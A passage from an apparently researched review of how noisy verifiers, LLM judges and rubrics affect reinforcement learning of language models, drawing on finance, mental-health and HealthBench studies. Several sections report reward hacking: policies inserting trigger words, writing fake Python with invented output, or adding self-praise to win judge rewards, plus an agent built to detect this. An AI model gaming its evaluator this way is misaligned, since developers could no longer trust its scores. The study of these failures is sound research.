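Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse, probably because of σ. When most answers are wrong, an evaluator has many more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, so false positives add more variation to the rewards. According to the formula, at a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the run with only false negatives should learn more than twice as fast as the other. (Rad and colleagues instead point to the formula's behaviour late in training, but that favours the run with only false positives, which did worse.) The order should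 reverse once the policy gets more than half its answers right, so the extra harm from false positives is mainly a problem in hard fields.

According to the formula, a policy trained on noisy rewards eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained on exact rewards, as long as J is positive. The experiment was too short to test this. The prediction fails if developers add a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back towards its starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a lower J lowers the policy's final accuracy.

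Policies differ in how much random error they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, even though that leaves J at 0.4 and should only have slowed training. Nearly all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, so the literature probably makes random errors look safer than they are.

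### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and changed how the errors were distributed within groups of answers. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one setting, each group had a 10% chance of having all its test results reversed. In another, each answer had a separate 10% chance of having its results reversed. The model's best score on separate problems was 0.900 with exact rewards, 0.891 with group errors and 0.864 with individual errors. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern.

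When all eight answers in a group are wrong and the evaluator accepts them all, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If it accepts only one, that answer gets a large positive advantage. In a group with both right and wrong answers, reversing every reward reverses every advantage, but if this happens to 10% of groups, the policy still gets nine updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction. An evaluator that misjudges every answer to a question can therefore do less harm than one that misjudges individual answers.

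The data are too weak to support the paper's title. With a 20% rate of group errors, the policy finished within one point of the exact-reward runs, but the 95% interval extends from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The setting with individual errors had only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a question came up, whereas a real evaluator with a gap in its knowledge would make the same mistake every time.

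### Errors the policy can trigger

In all these experiments the error rate stayed the same whatever the policy did. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors that depend on what the policy writes, so that training could change how often they occurred. They trained two policies for 500 steps each to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check the answers exactly, and measured the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

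| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

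The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by as much as 13.5. OLMo, unlike Qwen, lost more points from false negatives than from false positives, as the formula predicts for a policy that gets most answers right.

The false positives that the policies could trigger did far more damage. When the evaluator accepted near misses or answers containing "Certainly", accuracy rose at first and then levelled off well short of its potential. Under the "python" rule, accuracy collapsed. Both policies learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution. With "Certainly", they mostly put the word in front of a correct calculation.

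The initial value of J does not predict this. J starts high because the "python" rule never rejects a correct answer and at first accepts few wrong ones. But an answer with the trigger always receives a reward of 1, while an honest attempt by an untrained policy receives about 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the trigger more common, which raises the false positive rate and lowers J. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, all the rewards are equal, so the policy stops learning and its accuracy stays at whatever level it has reached.

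J can also underestimate how well training will work. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer in English, which put the false negative rate close to 1 and J close to 0 at the start. The error delayed learning but did not stop it. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo got past the checker by repeating English words until the language detector misclassified the text.

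To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's conditional advantage. They took the untrained policy's answers, calculated each answer's advantage under the exact checker and averaged this over the answers containing the trigger. A positive number means that such answers are better than average. They then trained OLMo on 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

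| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers associated with good answers led to a plateau because the policy kept calculating correctly while using them. Triggers associated with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start of training. Under the "reason step by" rule, the policy ended up repeating its instructions, which contain that phrase, instead of answering. A rare trigger associated with bad answers did little harm because the policy stopped using it before it could spread.

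An evaluator with a lower error rate can train a worse policy. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer false positives at the start, but both policies, especially OLMo, did worse than with the two-sided tolerance. The policies probably learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided rule.

Errors also do more damage when they are consistent. When the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the answers containing the word, learning was slow but neither policy fully collapsed. At 50%, neither policy exploited the rule. A likely reason is that the policies soon got the arithmetic right more than half the time, so doing it brought more reward than using the word.

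The rules were artificial and the task was simple, although the main results held over three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary judges also have triggers, and some accept answers with no content. The harder problem is that a developer can calculate conditional advantage only for a trigger somebody has already thought of, and only with an answer key for a sample of questions.

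### Biases in a rubric judge

Open-ended tasks have no exact checker to corrupt. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a rubric judge's ordinary score as the clean reward and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum, and could then see when its reward began to rise because of the bonus instead of better answers.

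The experiments tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on both instruction-following and health-advice tasks. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. It never discovered blessings in the instruction tasks or the fixed format in the health tasks, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Points lost on a related test |
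|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 9.6 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 4.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 3.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 11.3 |

The last column compares each policy with one trained without the bonus. The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers. Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio meant later discovery. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours good answers, which helps spread the features common in them and slows the spread of features common in poor answers.

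Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage in both sets of tasks. This fits the arithmetic results, in which the most damaging triggers were those that went with bad answers. Short trials could miss such exploits, since four of the six began after step 100, where Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics runs ended. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but similar exploitation has appeared in medical training without any planted bias.

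Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation by comparing answers from early and late in training. It could see the rubrics and the combined score but not the clean score. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of when exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. A monitor that judged each step separately missed three of the six. Every run contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

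### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

Some errors are systematic but give the policy no general trick to exploit. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, even rewards for matching labels meant to be wrong raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The labels were the model's own answers that had been marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked them and found that at least 16% were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

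They removed the correctly labelled problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. It finished 9.0 points below a model trained on correct labels on MATH500, 10.0 below on AIME and 8.5 below on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested box, so most of the apparent benefit of wrong labels may have come from learning the format. Average scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

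The average J hides this kind of error. On a mislabelled question, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one. The false negative rate for that question is 1 and the false positive rate is above zero, so J is negative. J may still be positive across the whole collection, but each repetition of a mislabelled question pushes the policy in the same wrong direction, so the errors never cancel.

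Labels taken from the policy's own mistakes are especially easy for it to match. The policy's average reward during training was 149% higher with these wrong labels than with the correct ones, so a developer without a separate test would have preferred the worse run. An evaluator that shares the policy's misconceptions would produce the same pattern of higher reward and worse performance.

Human mistakes did just as much damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 (62%) that contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. For a group that can afford only a few hundred expert labels, having a second expert check them may help more than adding labels.

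### Corrections that use known error rates

If an evaluator's error rates are known, it seems possible to undo their effect. Solving the equation for the true reward gives

corrected reward = (evaluator's reward − false positive rate) / J

In the example with a J of 0.75, an accepted answer would get a reward of 1.07 and a rejected one −0.27, so that correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers 0. Gupta and Joshi call this a backward correction. It requires knowing both error rates, and it magnifies chance variation when J is small. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies every difference between rewards by ten.

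The formula treats all accepted answers alike, so it doesn't separate correct answers from false positives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the correction completely, so the formula's developers apply it after that step. Egashira and colleagues describe the gain from such a correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, the size of each training update. That change can help when random errors have only slowed learning.

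A second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. Developers can estimate this during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker had an artificial bias against certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another correction raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with real reward models, whose error rates the researchers had estimated from labelled answers.

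The forward correction does not make up for wrong labels even when it uses the true error rates, which are overall rates and don't show which labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested it with those rates, along with four other modified versions of GRPO, on data with 50% wrong labels. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO with the same wrong labels. On the uncorrected database queries, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

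Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can trigger. There is little reason to expect either to work. The error rate measured at the start soon goes out of date, and once almost every answer triggers the error, J is close to zero and all the rewards are equal, so there is no difference left to correct.

An exact checker can supply the missing information. Egashira and colleagues replaced the corrupted checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The corrupted checker then accepted every answer, so its rewards cancelled out and the policy learned only from the exact steps.

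Arithmetic answers can be checked exactly without expert labour. In a field without a checker, using exact checks at one step in ten over 500 steps would mean checking answers at 50 steps. With 256 answers to 64 questions at each step, this would require 12,800 expert verdicts or 3,200 reference answers.

### Evaluators with natural errors

Real evaluators combine random errors, gaps in knowledge and exploitable biases. Plesner and colleagues replaced their exact checker with language models that read a program and predicted, without running it, whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with exact rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

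Both judges approved more than 90% of the correct answers, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often right. This looks like overoptimization driven by false positives. But there was only one run per judge, and each judge scored a different policy's answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared more judges by measuring how accurately various models, given a reference answer, could mark 2,000 answers to reasoning problems. Half of the answers were correct, and at least two people had checked each one. Yan, Jiang and colleagues then used several of the models as judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

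Because half the answers were correct, J equals twice the accuracy minus one, or about 0.62 for the 81% judge and 0.84 for the 92% judge. If the errors had been random, a J of 0.62 should only have slowed learning. Rad and colleagues' policy improved even with a J of 0.3. The 81% judge's errors were therefore probably systematic, or more frequent on the policy's own answers than on the test collection. The boundary is rough, since Yan and colleagues trained only one small policy and tested no judge between 81% and 92% accuracy.

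These judges also had reference answers. When Yan and colleagues took the references away from twelve models, accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points for all but the smallest. Qwen3-4B dropped from 92.0% to 74.4%, and the best of the twelve, with 235 billion parameters, reached only 80.2%. By the 81% boundary, none of them should be fit to train a policy without an answer key. But Agnihotri and Kapoor's ordinary judge also had no reference answers, and training with it produced most of the gain that training with the answer key did. Accuracy on a fixed collection of answers is not enough to judge whether an evaluator is good enough, because the result of training also depends on which answers the policy writes and which of the evaluator's errors it can learn to trigger repeatedly.

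## Finance, diet and mental health: judges compared with experts

Finance, dietetics and psychotherapy usually lack the exact checkers used in mathematics and programming, so it takes a specialist to tell how often a judge is wrong. Researchers therefore have specialists and judges grade the same answers and measure how often they agree.

### Finance questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The questions come in linked pairs, such as one on how an accounting standard treats short leases, followed by one on how a particular telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six language models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, and an answer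 with any mistake counted as wrong. The best model, GPT-4o, got 68.1% of the finance questions right.

Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows how well their right-or-wrong verdicts matched the human ones, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the expected agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, an observed 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

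| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Questions it answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
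| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance when grading questions it had answered wrongly. A human-written reference raised agreement sharply on the same answers, so missing knowledge is a more likely explanation than the questions being harder to grade. Qwen2.5 7B with human references also graded better than the much stronger GPT-4o without them.

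Having the judge write its own reference first didn't solve the problem. In an easier version of the test, where the judge picked the correct one of two answers, GPT-4o's own references raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer. They lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest, where it was comparing the answers with its own wrong answer.

A reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately falsified references. Experts with little time could therefore check a model's answers instead of writing their own, although this yields references only for questions that some model can already answer. The check is necessary, since Krumdick and colleagues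 found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the older test.

The judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading their own work than when grading other models' work. The gap was especially large when they had no reference answer or had written one themselves, as is usual when a policy judges itself.

Background material can provide part of the benefit of a reference answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it rose from 0.29 to 0.70 with the knowledge and 0.84 with the reference. A field with good textbooks but no answer key could therefore get about three quarters of the reference's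 benefit by showing the judge the right passage. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though this result was close to the noise.

### What dietitians and psychologists saw

Many professional answers aren't simply right or wrong. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 requests for advice in its field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the weaker GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 also judged the same pairs of answers.

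| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the judge | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the judge reproduced little of the experts' shared judgement. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points, but each field had only 25 requests, so a single request could account for the gain. The judge agreed most with people who had no training in the field. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences.

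In their written reasons, dietitians objected to false statements about carbohydrates and to a ketogenic diet recommended for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the request. It also rated detailed answers as clear, while the experts wanted short, plain ones. One psychologist worried that too much information could distress a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A policy trained on this judge's scores would probably learn to write longer answers that are no safer.

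### Later comparisons

Several later studies found much closer agreement, often in tasks with settled answers. In *QuArch* (2025), which covers computer architecture, a judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 89.4% of answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) compared judges with three finance professionals on tasks graded against reference answers and found kappas of 0.64 to 0.84.

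Results in law are mixed. Two judges in *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers to questions about statutes agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the correct answers but accepted only 3% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.82. The raters weren't legal specialists, because the official answer and the relevant documents contained the information they needed.

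*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that an LLM judge's grades differed substantially from the examiners' on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Examiners can also disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because it left out the decisive section of the law. Three leading models noted the same omission and gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Those scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7. A judge can therefore match the experts' average without resolving the question they disagree about.

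### When the right answer is one firm's opinion

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026 by the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines, tested models on six routine reading tasks. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example whether a news story matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank paper signals the direction of interest rates. In the other three, it separates new material from boilerplate in research documents and emails.

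With a simple prompt, leading models matched the labels of Bridgewater's investors about 50% of the time. Instructions written by the experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%, short of the 80% that the investors wanted for daily use. Automatic prompt optimization didn't improve the results. Investors find the tasks trivial but struggle to explain their choices, so they can put only part of what they know into a prompt. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, notes that the right answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows. A larger model with more public knowledge would therefore not necessarily do better.

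Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, using labels as the answer key. It first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong and the trained models did poorly. To save the experts' time, Bridgewater trained a model on the purchased labels, ran it on the same examples and sent the experts only those where the model and the label disagreed. This method misses any labelling mistake that the model has learned to repeat.

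Thinking Machines reported that Qwen3-235B scored 44.8% before training and 73.5% after ordinary GRPO. This was still below the best prompted leading model, so better labels alone were not enough. Changes to the training method, including training on one task at a time in rotation and keeping the policy close to its own best earlier version, raised the score to 84.7%. The resulting model made 30% fewer errors than that leading model, at about a fourteenth of the cost per task.

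The study didn't test training with a judge, because its rewards came from labels. If the best of the leading models had supplied the labels instead, about 22% would have been wrong by the investors' standards. Many of those errors would have come from the model consistently judging relevance differently from the investors, and consistent errors do not cancel out during training.

### A judge that is good enough for one policy

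How well a judge grades also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to grade one another's answers without references. The questions covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about texts. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J could therefore be at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one.

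Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. A single policy's errors could also become harder to spot as it improves. But Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor's evaluator kept up with its policy for 100 steps, but it was a much larger model than the policy.

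Judges accepted nearly all correct answers to easy problems but rejected many correct answers to hard ones. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solution is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard. On one set of hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues produced the same failure by giving judges their own wrong answers as references. A policy that has become better than its judge at solving the problems could therefore lose reward for correct answers.

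Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On hard mathematics problems, however, even the stronger judges levelled off at a balanced accuracy of around 0.65, a J of 0.30. A better judge may therefore help least on the problems that a specialist field most needs an expert to grade.

### Whether several judges can replace an expert

If one judge lacks knowledge, a panel of judges from different companies might fill the gaps, provided their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

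Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

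On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

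Models also share mistakes in expert fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models never beat the best individual judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

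Panels are still a reasonable safeguard in low-resource domains, because a developer without expert labels can't tell which judge is best and may pick a poor one. On the main dataset, Kohli's panel scored 4.5 points higher than the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score of a judge picked at random.

Voting among judges offers less protection in training because it mainly removes errors that differ from judge to judge. The policy can still exploit the errors that the judges share, which may be why Rentschler and Roberts's panel of four did not prevent a collapse.

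Experts are still necessary even with a statistical correction for the judge's bias. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### From agreement to training

These studies compared judges with experts but did not train a policy on the judge's scores, so high agreement is not yet evidence that training would work. The tests may also be too easy. Krumdick and colleagues paired answers from two different models, and they say that large differences in quality can make the choice fairly simple. Szymanski and colleagues likewise compared a strong model with a weak one. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy and are likely to be much more alike.

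Other training results confirm that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set is only a rough guide to how well it trains a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one at marking mathematics answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another case, a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, which in a specialist field means asking experts to grade twice.

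## Medical answers and research plans: rubrics in place of reference answers

Without reference answers, the judges in the finance test did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. Many medical and research questions have no single correct answer to give a judge, but people can often list what a good answer must contain. This list, called a rubric, replaces the reference answer.

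*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity that quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Without help, a judge model would need enough medical knowledge to prefer the smaller dose. With the rubric, it awards five points for applying the formula, five for recommending about 150 over four hours, and four for explaining why the first dose should be partial. Almost any model can check whether an answer recommends 150, because whoever wrote the rubric has already made the hard medical judgement.

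### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for an explanation and −4 for a dangerous recommendation. This formula rewards avoiding a fault instead of penalising the fault, so an answer without a dangerous recommendation gets 4 points. If it also has the right dose but no explanation, its reward is (5 + 0 + 4)/(5 + 3 + 4) = 9/12 = 0.75. If the judge wrongly credits the missing explanation, the reward rises to 1.0, the same as for a perfect answer.

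Another common version subtracts points when the fault is present and divides by the positive weights only. The same answer then earns 5/8, or about 0.63. For a given prompt, the two versions differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which GRPO removes when it standardizes the rewards. This no longer holds if developers raise negative scores to zero, as in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025). If two answers have no merits and only one is dangerous, both then get the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the harmless one.

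Splitting one judgement into many also reduces random error. If the judge errs independently and at the same rates on twelve equally weighted criteria, the random error in the score is about 29% as large as with a single yes-or-no verdict. A mistake in the rubric, like a wrong label in Zhu and Kang's experiments, does not average out, because the judge applies the same bad criterion to every answer to that prompt.

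### HealthBench and its physicians

Most research on medical rubrics uses HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

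OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether answers met specific criteria, and measured the model's agreement with them by macro F1. The F1 score for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians confirm and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader reproduces. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

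GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, it scored 0.707 for agreement with the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians' agreement with one another. Open models score nearly as high. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, and Ye and colleagues report 0.670 for Qwen3-32B.

Matching physicians is a low bar here because they often disagree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders. Differences in how strict physicians were explained very little of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts might raise agreement somewhat, but these features explained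 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The test also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas most criteria in the training rubrics are written for a single conversation. A judge may behave differently on the two kinds. According to *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the conversation-specific ones.

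### Training with a rubric or with one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science rubrics. Both had a reference answer to work from. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

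The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the score adds up the weights of those the response meets: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. For comparison, they also trained a policy with a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

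The implicit version did best overall. Its relative gains over the policy trained without rubrics were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well on that test too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more convincing.

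The most successful reward therefore didn't use the weighted formula. The rubric's criteria seem to help a judge more than the formula does. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which faults matter. Confusing wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention", so an answer meets it by committing the fault.

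A rubric made the most difference to the weakest judge. The table shows the HealthBench-style scores of policies trained with four different judges.

| Judge used in training | One overall score | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 |

With a rubric, the 7-billion-parameter judge, which was no larger than the policy, produced a better policy than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges. The gains with the two larger judges are too small to mean much. In a separate test without training, a rubric helped judges of every size tell a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy, and the smaller judges improved most.

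### What the reference answer contributes

To find out how much the source of the rubric matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The conversations come with rubrics written by physicians, and most also have a clinician-approved ideal answer.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge gives one score, no reference | 23.9 |
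| Judge gives one score, sees reference | 31.7 |
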